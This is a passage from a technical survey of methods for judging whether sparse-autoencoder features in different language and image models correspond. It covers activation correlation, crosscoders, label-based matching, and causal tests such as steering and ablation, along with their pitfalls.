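All these rules can pair unrelated latents, because every latent has a best partner, however poor. Researchers therefore also need a minimum correlation, but they don't agree on what it should be. For latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2, Balcells and colleagues settled on about 0.95. Lan and colleagues required only 0.1, though they combined it with other filters.

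### Matching latents across language models

Lan and colleagues compared SAEs for several pairs of models, including Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and two generations of Google's Gemma models. They ran the Pythia models on 30,000 tokens of web text and the Gemma models on 22,500. They then paired each latent in one model with the most highly correlated latent in the other.

They then filtered the pairs, which typically left about 20% of them. They dropped any pair in which a latent had a space, line break, padding token or common punctuation mark among its five strongest examples, because such latents may respond to the context rather than to the token itself. For example, a latent active on the "!" in "I am BOB!" might respond to names, while one active on the "!" in "that cat ate!" might respond to food. The two latents in a pair also had to share at least one word among their top five tokens,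 and no two pairs could share a latent.

Lan and colleagues tested whether the remaining latents were arranged similarly in both models by comparing their decoder directions, using two measures that don't depend on the models' axes. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) looks for combinations of the main dimensions in each space that correlate strongly across the pairs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distances between directions within each model and tests whether latents that are close together in one model have partners that are close together in the other. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement.

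SVCCA between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired latents at random. RSA was much lower, at 0.195, but far above its random baseline of 0.0004. Middle layers generally matched best. *Semantic Convergence*, which compared the same two models, reports a peak SVCCA of 0.73 with one-to-one pairs and 0.69 when latents could share a partner, so the pairing rule made little difference to this measure.

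These scores describe the arrangement of the latents that survived the filters, not the share of features the models have in common. A set of pairs can have a fairly high average correlation of 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03. The 20% doesn't measure that share either, because the filters also remove punctuation latents that both models may have, and features that one SAE splits more finely than the other.

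Lan and colleagues used keywords to group latents into categories such as emotions and countries, though they didn't use natural-language labels to form pairs. They generated the keywords with GPT-4 and removed ambiguous ones. A latent belonged to a category if one of the category's keywords was among the latent's top five tokens. They then compared the pairs within each category with shuffled pairs from the same category. The table shows some of the SVCCA scores comparing layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B.

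| Category | Pythia, matched | Pythia, shuffled | Gemma, matched | Gemma, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for countries in the Gemma models. The matched pairs also scored higher than random sets of latents of the same size.

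Both latents in each shuffled pair belong to the same category and could share a broad label such as "emotions", so their low scores show that the category alone doesn't identify the right partner. A typical label is narrower, but even single keywords left several candidates. For example, among the 24 emotion pairs in the Pythia models, four latents in each model had "pain" among their top tokens. Lan and colleagues also tried pairing latents only by similarity of meaning, which worked well in some cases but not consistently.

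The researchers ran several controls. An SAE compared with itself scored 99% to 100%. SAEs trained on a version of Pythia-70m with random weights had little in common with SAEs trained on the real model, so the similarity doesn't come only from the text. However, two SAEs trained on the real Pythia-70m from different random starts had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 at the same layer. They had trained these SAEs on much less text than the public ones, which probably made the SAEs worse.

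In the revised version of their paper, Lan and colleagues accordingly claim only that language models learn "weakly universal" features and that SAEs can capture some of these features and the relations between them. They don't claim that different SAEs consistently find the same features, and they acknowledge that a notable fraction of latents are specific to one SAE.

### A Transformer and a Mamba model

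*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used correlation to compare two models with different architectures, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Pythia is a Transformer, the usual type of language model, in which each token can draw directly on earlier ones. Mamba instead carries information forward in a running state. Both models split text into tokens in the same way and were trained on the same dataset, the Pile.

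Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They ran both models on a million tokens and recorded, for each Pythia latent $i$, its highest correlation with any of the roughly 590,000 Mamba latents,

$$\rho_i = \max_j r_{ij}.$$

The average was 0.74, and more than 30% of the Pythia latents had a partner above 0.95. Partners tended to be at the same relative depth, so a latent from layer 6 of 12 in Pythia usually matched one from around layer 12 of 24 in Mamba. Neurons, by contrast, showed almost no similarity between the two models.

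Wang and colleagues made two further comparisons to see how much of the remaining difference came from the architecture. Pythia's latents had an average best correlation of 0.76 with latents from a Pythia model trained with another random seed, and 0.81 with latents from a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. So about 0.19 of the 0.26 shortfall from a perfect correlation appears even when the model is the same, and the change of architecture accounts for only about 0.02.

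The researchers also inspected pairs by hand. Those with correlations near 1 were mostly simple features, active on a single token such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features usually had best correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The two latents in these pairs often shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples. Below about 0.2, most latents had no recognisable meaning. GPT-4o's ratings supported both patterns. Complex features scored lower, and interpretability dropped clearly at a correlation of about 0.2.

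Labels and activations are most likely to disagree in the middle range of correlations. Two latents for a broad theme such as togetherness could easily get the same label and have a correlation of 0.5. Whether they count as shared depends on how much difference in activation strength one accepts. A correlation threshold of 0.95 would reject most such pairs and keep mainly the single-token features, which are probably the least surprising for two language models to share. Wang and colleagues note that a pair with a higher correlation isn't necessarily more similar in meaning.

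### When a match seems to be missing

A low best correlation doesn't show that the other model lacks the feature. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* treats the correlation as a "noisy lower bound" on similarity for two reasons. One network may combine dogs' ears and snouts in a single concept while the other separates them. The extracted concepts also reconstruct each network's activations only approximately, so they leave out part of what it represents.

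A short calculation shows how much splitting can lower the correlation. Suppose that one model has a latent whose activation is $e + s$, where $e$ is the response to ears and $s$ the response to snouts, and that the other model has a separate latent for each. If $e$ and $s$ are uncorrelated and vary equally, the best correlation is

$$r(e+s,\, e) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(e)}{\sqrt{2\operatorname{Var}(e)}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(e)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71.$$

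With $n$ parts instead of two, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$. The "San Francisco" latent that Templeton and colleagues found in a small SAE split into eleven in a larger one. Under the same assumptions, the broad latent would correlate at most about 0.30 with any narrow one, even though the narrow latents together carry all of its information.

The researchers solve this by using a linear regression to predict the concept from all the neurons in the other network's layer. They then measure the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths of the concept. In the example above, adding the responses to ears and snouts would give a correlation of 1. When they compared image networks, the regression usually gave a higher similarity than the best single partner did.

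Researchers tested this method on a feature that one network should lack. They trained two networks to recognise bird species from photographs, adding a pink square to some of them. The square was a clue to one species in the first network's training images and appeared at random in the second's. The first network had a concept for the square, but the second network's activations predicted it with a correlation near zero. Those activations still predicted two other concepts well, including one for water in the background.

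The differences are subtler in ordinary networks. One network has a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The regression on a second network underestimated this concept in images with hands and people, and overestimated it in images of weight plates. "Weightlifting" would be a reasonable label for both the concept and the second network's approximation of it. The researchers caution that the two may have the same top images but unrelated activation strengths on all other images. A labeller that sees only the top images would probably give both the same label.

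Regression may also overstate how well two networks match. If a weighted sum of neurons predicts a concept, the information is present in the layer, but the network may not use that sum for anything. The method is better for showing that information is missing than for showing that two networks have the same unit.

### Well-labelled latents with no counterpart

A clear, accurate label may not be evidence that a feature is shared, because even a good SAE may miss an obvious feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) provides evidence for this. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

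Because these SAEs share a space, Paulo and Belrose could match latents by their weights instead of their activations. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the encoder directions and, separately, the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Choosing each latent's nearest neighbour instead of using the Hungarian algorithm gave essentially the same share for Pythia.

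Adding more SAEs to the comparison reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

They then had Llama 3.1 70B label the latents, using examples from the whole range of activations, and calculated detection scores. Latents shared by more SAEs scored higher on average, but many latents found in only one SAE also scored well. The table shows three latents from one SAE and the latents the algorithm paired them with in another.

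| Cosine similarity | Label in one SAE (score) | Label in the other SAE (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Country names abbreviated in US Supreme Court citations (0.865) | Single characters or small groups of characters within longer words (0.56) |
| 0.27 | Definite articles and other words common in legal language (0.91) | Punctuation or short words connecting clauses (0.46) |
| 0.75 | Percent symbols for proportions or rates (0.95) | Percentage symbols after numbers (0.97) |

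Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs as illustrations, from cases below 0.7 where one label scored well and the other badly, so the pairs don't show how often this happens. They do show that a good label can describe a latent that another SAE lacks, even when both SAEs were trained on the same model. A label's high score is therefore weak evidence that the feature is shared.

If two SAEs for the same model share fewer than half of their latents, a latent without a counterpart in another model may reflect a difference between the SAEs rather than between the models. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

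The 42% is a share of matches, so it can't be compared directly with the average correlation of 0.81 that Wang and colleagues found between SAEs for one model. Wang and colleagues also searched the SAEs of every layer for each latent's best partner, and they used an older type of SAE, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more consistent across seeds. Within one type, overlap decreased with SAE size and increased with longer training.

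### Rare features, narrow texts and different tokens

Correlations are unreliable for rare features. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 will be active on about three tokens in a sample of 30,000. If two unrelated latents are each active only once, and on the same token, their correlation is exactly 1. If either is never active, the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by zero. A sample of a million tokens is much safer because it would contain about 100 activations. Rare latents are also the least likely to have a counterpart. In Paulo and Belrose's study, the rarest tended to have no match in any other SAE.

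A larger sample doesn't help if it lacks text on which the two features behave differently. In the ten-token example, the trade latent's correlation with model A's latent was 0.16, but over only the first four tokens, "She drank black coffee", it was 0.93. A corpus of recipes and café reviews could likewise make the two latents look like the same feature. Lan and colleagues got similar results from two collections of web text, and when they tripled the number of tokens, but this doesn't show what would happen with computer code or Serbian.

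Different tokenizers make it harder to decide which activations to compare. One model's tokenizer might keep "coffee" as a single token, while another's splits it into "cof" and "fee". If the second model's latent activates only on "fee", comparing the first model's "coffee" with the second model's "cof" would miss the match. One remedy is to take the highest activation over each word, but this discards where in the word the latent activated. Lan and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing only models that share a tokenizer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, which compares Llama with Qwen, aligns activations by expanding the window of text until the meanings correspond.

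The researchers call this method semantic window expansion, and they used it to collect 100 million aligned pairs of activations.

### Dictionaries trained on several models

Training a crosscoder, a single SAE for two models, required the aligned pairs. A standard crosscoder reads both models' activations, averages the two encoders' outputs to give each latent one activation, and rebuilds each model's activations with a separate decoder. Each latent is therefore active in both models at the same time by construction, so correlating its activation in model A with its activation in model B would be meaningless.

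Researchers instead compare the lengths of the two decoder directions. For latent $k$, with directions $d_k^A$ and $d_k^B$, the relative length is

$$R_k = \frac{\lVert d_k^A \rVert}{\lVert d_k^A \rVert + \lVert d_k^B \rVert}.$$

A value near 1 means the latent contributes almost only to model A, and a value near 0.5 means it contributes about equally to both. But training favours latents that help rebuild both models, so it tends to find shared features before exclusive ones. In tests on artificial data with known features, every type of crosscoder learned the exclusive features later. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reduces this bias by reserving some latents for each model. This recovered more exclusive features in the artificial data, but it usually also produced more false ones, including shared features that looked exclusive.

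*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared although their decoder directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The paper concludes that the training objective overestimates what the models share. That may be right, but the low cosine similarity is weak evidence for it if the models were trained separately. Their axes would then differ, so even a truly shared feature could point in unrelated directions.

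Crosscoders can also undercount shared features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base model with a version trained for conversation. If a latent contributes less to the base model, the penalty that keeps activations sparse can shrink its base decoder direction to zero, even though the feature is present. In other cases, different latents reconstruct the same information in the base model. Most of the latents that seemed to belong only to the chat model had one of these problems. The paper suggests that a crosscoder that limits the number of active latents, instead of penalising their strength, may avoid both.

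In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) kept a separate encoder for each model, so activations could still differ between models. They trained one set of 6,144 latents on three image networks, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. At each step, they encoded the activations of one randomly chosen network and used the result to rebuild the activations of all three.

Over 1,000 latents were active equally often in all three networks. This alone doesn't show a match, since a latent could be active on 100 image patches in each network without any patch in common. The co-fire proportion measures this overlap. It is the share of a latent's activations in one network that occur on patches where the latent is active in all three, and it was 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP. So many latents were active on different patches in different networks, even though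 the training pushes the networks towards a common set of latents.

Thasarathan and colleagues also looked for the shared latents in SAEs trained on each network separately. Only 23% had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in the SigLIP SAE, 26% in the DINOv2 SAE and 38% in the ViT SAE. They take this as a sign that joint training finds features that separate training misses, but acknowledge that joint training selects for features that all the networks represent well. Some of the mismatch may come from training the SAEs separately, since Paulo and Belrose found that even SAEs trained on the same model can differ substantially.

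### Same activations, different uses

Even a reliable correlation doesn't show what a feature does. One experiment in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* replaced a concept's strengths in one network with those predicted from another, then measured the change in the first network's output. Worse predictions changed the output more for important concepts but had no effect for unimportant ones, so the same difference in activations can have a large effect or none.

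Two latents with a correlation of 1 can also have different effects, as with the earlier pair of coffee latents, where only one affected the prediction of "milk". The correlation depends on their encoders, which determine when they are active, but not on their decoder directions or on how later layers respond to them.

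## Comparing same-label features by what they do

Most labels come from the text that activates a latent, so they describe when the latent is active, not how it affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model more likely to write about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A labeller given only those sentences might label the feature "business competition". A latent in another model could have the same label and activate on the same sentences, yet make words such as "profit" more likely.

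Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested how much a feature's label tells us about its effects. They steered a model with the labeled feature and, separately, with each of two random features, collecting a set of texts for each. A language model then had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For SAE latents in Gemma-2's residual stream, it picked correctly 49% of the time using labels based on activating text, and 57% of the time using labels based on the tokens a latent promotes. Labels based on inputs therefore carry some information about effects, but too little to establish that two latents with the same label do the same thing.

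Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a label's success in predicting a latent's activations on new text is evidence of an association, but showing that the latent has a causal role requires an intervention, such as ablation or steering.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly make the model produce certain tokens. They score each latent on both roles using a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. To get this list, they pass the direction through the model's final step, which turns activations into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. This shortcut, the logit lens, skips the layers in between.

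For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent and find the most activating token in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

The score is high if the latent responds to the same tokens that it promotes.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent's activation by ten times the largest latent activation on the prompt. Among the 20 listed tokens, they find the one that the model now ranks highest. With $r$ as its rank, $p$ as its probability and $|V|$ as the size of the vocabulary,

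$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

The vocabulary is large, so a token near the top of the ranking contributes almost exactly its probability.

A latent in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model responds to the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering mostly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promotes "hair", and moderate steering led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess. None of the tokens that most activated this latent was on its list of promoted tokens, so a label based on the activating tokens might not mention hair.

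Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this was reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both. Two latents with the same label are therefore likely to have different roles if one comes from an early layer and the other from a late one.

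A latent with a low output score may still have an effect. The test uses one short prompt and 20 tokens, so it could miss a latent that changes the grammar of a sentence or helps a later layer find a name.

### The "AI self-disclaimer" latents

Researchers often check a label by steering with the latent at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this can make an incomplete label look correct. They varied the strength and also steered with several latents at once and with random directions. They call the full set of combinations a steering grid.

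One latent in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on responses such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The model answered eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", twelve times each at every steering strength.

| Steering coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

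The disclaimer rate fell both when the latent was added and when it was subtracted. If the latent simply produced disclaimers, adding more of it should have kept the rate high. At +500 the model often replaced the disclaimer with a contemplative voice, in one case writing that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of introspection rose from 0.6 to 15.2 per 100 words.

However, the steered text was often poor. Only 12 of the 96 responses at +500 were intact by the researchers' measure of repetition and variety, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The model had partly broken down, which could account for some of the missing disclaimers.

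The case was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where one latent's label mentions AI self-disclaimers and comparisons with humans. Steering with this latent at a coefficient of −200 reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of responses and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%. The text was almost as varied as without steering.

Matching by label would probably pair these two latents, but steering with one produced the voice of a contemplative philosopher and steering with the other produced a collective "we", at coefficients of opposite sign. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two models answered different questions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also can't say how common such switches are. They tested the 50 latents in Qwen most associated with its introspective style and found no other coherent switch, but by the time steering was strong enough to change the style,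 the text had usually become repetitive.

### Ablating a latent and its match

Li compared effects directly in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, using SAEs that differ only in their random seed. Li first paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the greatest total similarity between decoder directions. Li then ablated a latent in the first SAE, ran the model's later layers, and recorded the change in the model's output. Li did the same with the matched latent in the second SAE and compared the two changes.

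If $\delta$ is the change from the first ablation and $\delta'$ the change from the second, the output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

where the sums run over a set of images that neither SAE trained on. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. A second change in the same direction but half as large has an error of exactly 0.25. If the two changes are equally large, the angle between them can be at most about 29 degrees.

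The error can depend on which latent comes first. In the example where the second latent has half the effect of the first, swapping them makes the second effect twice as large as the first, and the error becomes 1.

Li tested three settings, each with five SAEs. From each SAE, Li sampled 128 latents and compared each with its match in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. The last column of the table covers only strong matches, where cosine similarity exceeds 0.7 for both the decoder and encoder directions.

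| Setting | Latents per SAE | All pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

These passes are very unlikely to be due to chance. Li also matched the latents with those of SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random during training, and none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed. A third control, run in two of the settings, used SAEs trained on random vectors with the same overall statistics as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed.

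The strong matches are especially relevant to counting shared features because they meet nearly the same standard that Paulo and Belrose used for language models. In the first setting, 41% of them fail the output test. The large variation in pass rate between settings is harder to explain. An edit at layer 6 goes through more of the model than one at layer 11, but the SAEs at layer 6 also have far more latents active at once (about 552 per image patch, versus 76 in the third setting).

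A single match may fail because the second SAE splits the feature among several latents. Li tested this by replacing the single match with a combination of up to eight latents, and then with a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE. Splitting explains few of the failures, since the weighted sum passed in 1,852 cases in the third setting, only 62 more than the single match, and the gains were similarly small in the other two settings.

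### Predicting the effect from the layer

Running the later layers for every ablation is slow, so Li also looked for a cheaper test that compares what the two latents add at the layer where the SAEs operate. On one image patch, the first latent adds its activation $z$ times its direction $d$, and the second adds $z'd'$. Both directions have length 1, so the squared distance between these contributions is

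$$z^2 + z'^2 - 2zz'\,(d \cdot d').$$

Adding this up over all patches and dividing by the sum of $z^2$ gives the layer error,

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $r$ is the overall size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's, and $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists of activations. For rarely active latents, $\rho$ is close to the correlation between the two lists.

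Suppose two latents are equally strong ($r = 1$) and point in almost the same direction ($c = 0.98$). If their activations are also very similar, with $\rho = 0.95$, the layer error is $2 - 2 \times 0.98 \times 0.95 = 0.138$, which is below 0.25, so the pair passes. With $\rho = 0.60$, the error is 0.824 and the pair fails, although the directions are the same.

For given values of $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. A pair can therefore pass only if $c\rho$ is at least $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.87, so even features whose directions agree perfectly need an activation correlation of at least 0.87. The complex features that Wang and colleagues paired at correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 would fail.

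The layer error mispredicted the output test's result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li introduced this rule after seeing the main results, but it also did well on new images and a new sample of latents. At layer 6 it took 0.01 seconds per pair, while the output test took 1.08.

A few pairs agree at the layer but not at the output. Li found eight pairs on which the two tests consistently disagreed and retested them on new images. The tests still disagreed on one pair, with a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451. Small differences between these two latents evidently grow in the later layers. So similar activations and directions nearly always predicted similar effects here, but they didn't guarantee them.

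### Did the matched latents keep their names?

Li also asked whether latents that pass the output test keep the same name in the other SAE. The names came from a public image collection in which people had outlined objects. Li named a latent after an object category if at least half of its activation fell within that category's outlines in each of two sets of images. More than nine in ten latents got no name in any setting, so Li concluded that the question couldn't be answered.

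Among the named pairs, all 201 that passed had the same name in both SAEs, but so did 29 of the 30 that failed. In this small sample, a shared name hardly distinguished latents with the same effect from latents with different effects. The sample is weak evidence about label matching in general, because Li had already paired the latents by direction and the names came from a short list of objects.

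### Two models without a common output

Li's experiment compares SAEs trained on the same model. Both ablations change that model's output, so researchers can subtract one change from the other. This usually isn't possible between different models. For example, DINOv2 turns an image into 257 vectors and SigLIP turns it into 196, and the axes of their vectors have no shared meaning. Researchers therefore need another way to compare effects across models.

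For language models, one option is to compare the tokens that each latent promotes. This takes little computation, but the same concept can appear as different tokens. Ognev and colleagues report a latent for layers of rock that promotes "sedimentary" in Gemma-3 and Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. They treat the overlap between token lists as a lower bound on the real agreement.

Many latents also promote no recognisable group of tokens. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for latents whose most promoted tokens were similar in spelling and meaning, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma-2 models met their criteria. The share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, it started near zero and rose to more than half in the last layer. Liu and Deng attribute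 this difference to Gemma-2 using the same matrix to read and predict tokens, while Llama uses two separate ones. Early latents in Gemma and Llama could therefore detect the same word but promote very different tokens.

The lists reflect real effects for the latents that qualify. When Liu and Deng ablated these latents, the logit of the most promoted token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Ablating other latents of similar strength changed it by 0.02 to 0.13.

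A second option is to change the feature while the model runs and measure how its predictions change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fix a feature at a high activation on 32 random pieces of text and record the average change in every token's logit. If two models have the same vocabulary, as Pythia and Mamba do, one could put their logit changes into Li's formula. Changes in probability are harder to compare because they depend on how confident each model was before the change. For example, if ablation lowers the log-odds of "milk" by 2 in both models, its probability might fall from 50% to 12% in one and from 99% to 93% in the other.

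Researchers can also compare how features affect performance on a task. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) studied latents associated with translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. In each model, 22 latents appeared in all four of the language settings used to find them, so they seemed good candidates for general translation features. But in each model only one of the 22 clearly improved translation when amplified and made it worse when ablated. The effects of the other 21 were small, inconsistent or in the wrong direction. The label "translation" would have been a poor guide to what these latents did, even though it might have fairly described when they were active.

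The last option is to move a latent from one model into the other. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between the residual streams of small and large language models. Each map multiplies an activation vector by a matrix $M$ and adds a constant vector, so a direction $d$ in one model becomes $Md$ in the other. They used these maps to transfer SAEs and steering vectors, and the transferred steering vectors worked well. Features about meaning transferred noticeably differently from features about structure.

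With such a map, one could test whether two latents match by running both models on the same text and replacing latent A's contribution in model A with the mapped contribution of latent B. If they match, model A's output should stay almost the same. Li's formula applies again, because the outputs before and after the replacement both come from model A. Li cites earlier work that checked matches between layers of one language model by replacing one feature with another. Between models, a failed substitution might only mean that the map is inaccurate. As a control, one would also substitute other latents from model B, to check that none of them preserves model A's output equally well.

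### The same algorithm in a Transformer and a Mamba model

Wang and colleagues compared larger parts of two models by what those parts do. They studied induction, in which a model completes a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. For example, if "Ada" appears again after "Ada Lovelace", the model predicts "Lovelace". Transformers do this mainly with two components called attention heads. The first passes information about each token to the next token's position, so the position of "Lovelace" holds the information that "Ada" came before it. The second finds that position when the model processes the repeated "Ada", and copies "Lovelace" from it.

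Mamba has no attention heads, so Wang and colleagues had to find out which parts perform this task. They used path patching, which replaces activations along one route through the model with activations from an altered text, here one with a different word in place of "Lovelace". If the logit of "Lovelace" drops, that route matters. The largest drop came from replacing the running state in layer 17. They then traced this state's information to the token after "Lovelace", where a local operation combines "Ada" and "Lovelace".

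Wang and colleagues conclude that both models implement the same algorithm, because both store a token together with the one before it and look up the pair later. But Mamba stores the pair one token later than a Transformer would, and the researchers don't know why.

"Completes repeated sequences" would be a good label for both circuits, and in this case causal evidence supports it. But the researchers acknowledge that the comparison is qualitative and doesn't measure how similar the circuits are. It also covers whole components of the models, not the pairs of latents they had matched by correlation.

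### How causal tests can mislead

Steering results depend on how strongly a feature is steered. The three "references to coffee" latents in Llama, for example, needed very different coefficients before the model wrote about coffee. The same coefficient can also be a small change in one model and a large one in another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that the activation vectors they steered have an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen and 35 in Llama, so adding 10 units is less than 1% of the average length in Qwen and nearly 30% in Llama.

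Researchers can express the strength as a fraction of this length, or adjust it until both models' predictions have changed by the same amount. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the second method to compare features within a model. The choice of method can affect the result. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) found that the agreement between interventions depended on how strength was controlled, even with the same model, SAE and group of features.

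Li chose ablation because it has no strength to adjust, but researchers still have to choose what value replaces the original. If a component averages 3 and has a value of 8 on some token, setting it to zero lowers it by 8, while setting it to its average lowers it by 5. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats these as two doses of the same intervention.

Ablation can also understate what a latent does, because other parts of the model may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer caused another to increase its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation after removing single attention heads, though it was imperfect and noisy.

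Information may also be present in several places from the start. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined latents in GPT-2 that help it choose the right name in sentences with two people. Ablating one of them reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.67 logits on average but had almost no effect on sentences about other names. Yet when the researchers ablated fifteen such latents together, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts. For this reason, *Many Are My Names* (2026) steers in both directions instead of ablating. It adds that a model can often recover the missing information from another token.

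Two models could therefore have the same feature but different backups for it, and ablation would make the features look different. Ablating several latents together can help. In Qwen, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three latents that they could suppress one at a time without affecting a recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three, 4 of 12 recipes contained meaningless placeholders such as "Vc. 100+". Random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount produced such placeholders in 2 of 400 recipes.

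Strong interventions can also push a model into states that no ordinary text produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that this is sometimes harmless but can also activate normally dormant pathways. The model then gives the expected output by a route it doesn't otherwise use. Two latents could both make their models write about coffee under strong steering even if only one does so at normal strength. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), these cases are hard to detect because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

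Automated checks may also miss the damage. In some of the steered text that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined, word variety had fallen to about a third of its normal level, but a standard test for broken text flagged none of it. A study that only counted mentions of coffee would score such text as a success.

### Whether a shared feature must have the same effect

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways components of two models can correspond. They can perform the same function, appear at the same stage of training, occupy similar positions, interact with other components in similar ways, or lie in similar regions of the space of weights or activations. Trott calls function the minimal standard, and probably the only one strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing.

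The other kinds of correspondence don't always occur together or alongside a match in function. Trott studied attention heads that look at the preceding token, using Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random seeds. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every case, but in different layers. To the objection that function alone determines whether heads match, Trott replies that timing and layer are still informative, and that a match is more convincing when the heads agree in several respects.

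It is less clear how to apply this standard to features. Trott identified the heads by where they direct attention, and acknowledges that this doesn't show what they contribute to the model's predictions. Similarly, a latent's "function" could mean detecting coffee or making the model mention coffee.

The second meaning depends on more than the latent. If ablating a latent changes the activations only slightly, the change in the output is approximately

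$$\delta \approx -z\,Jd,$$

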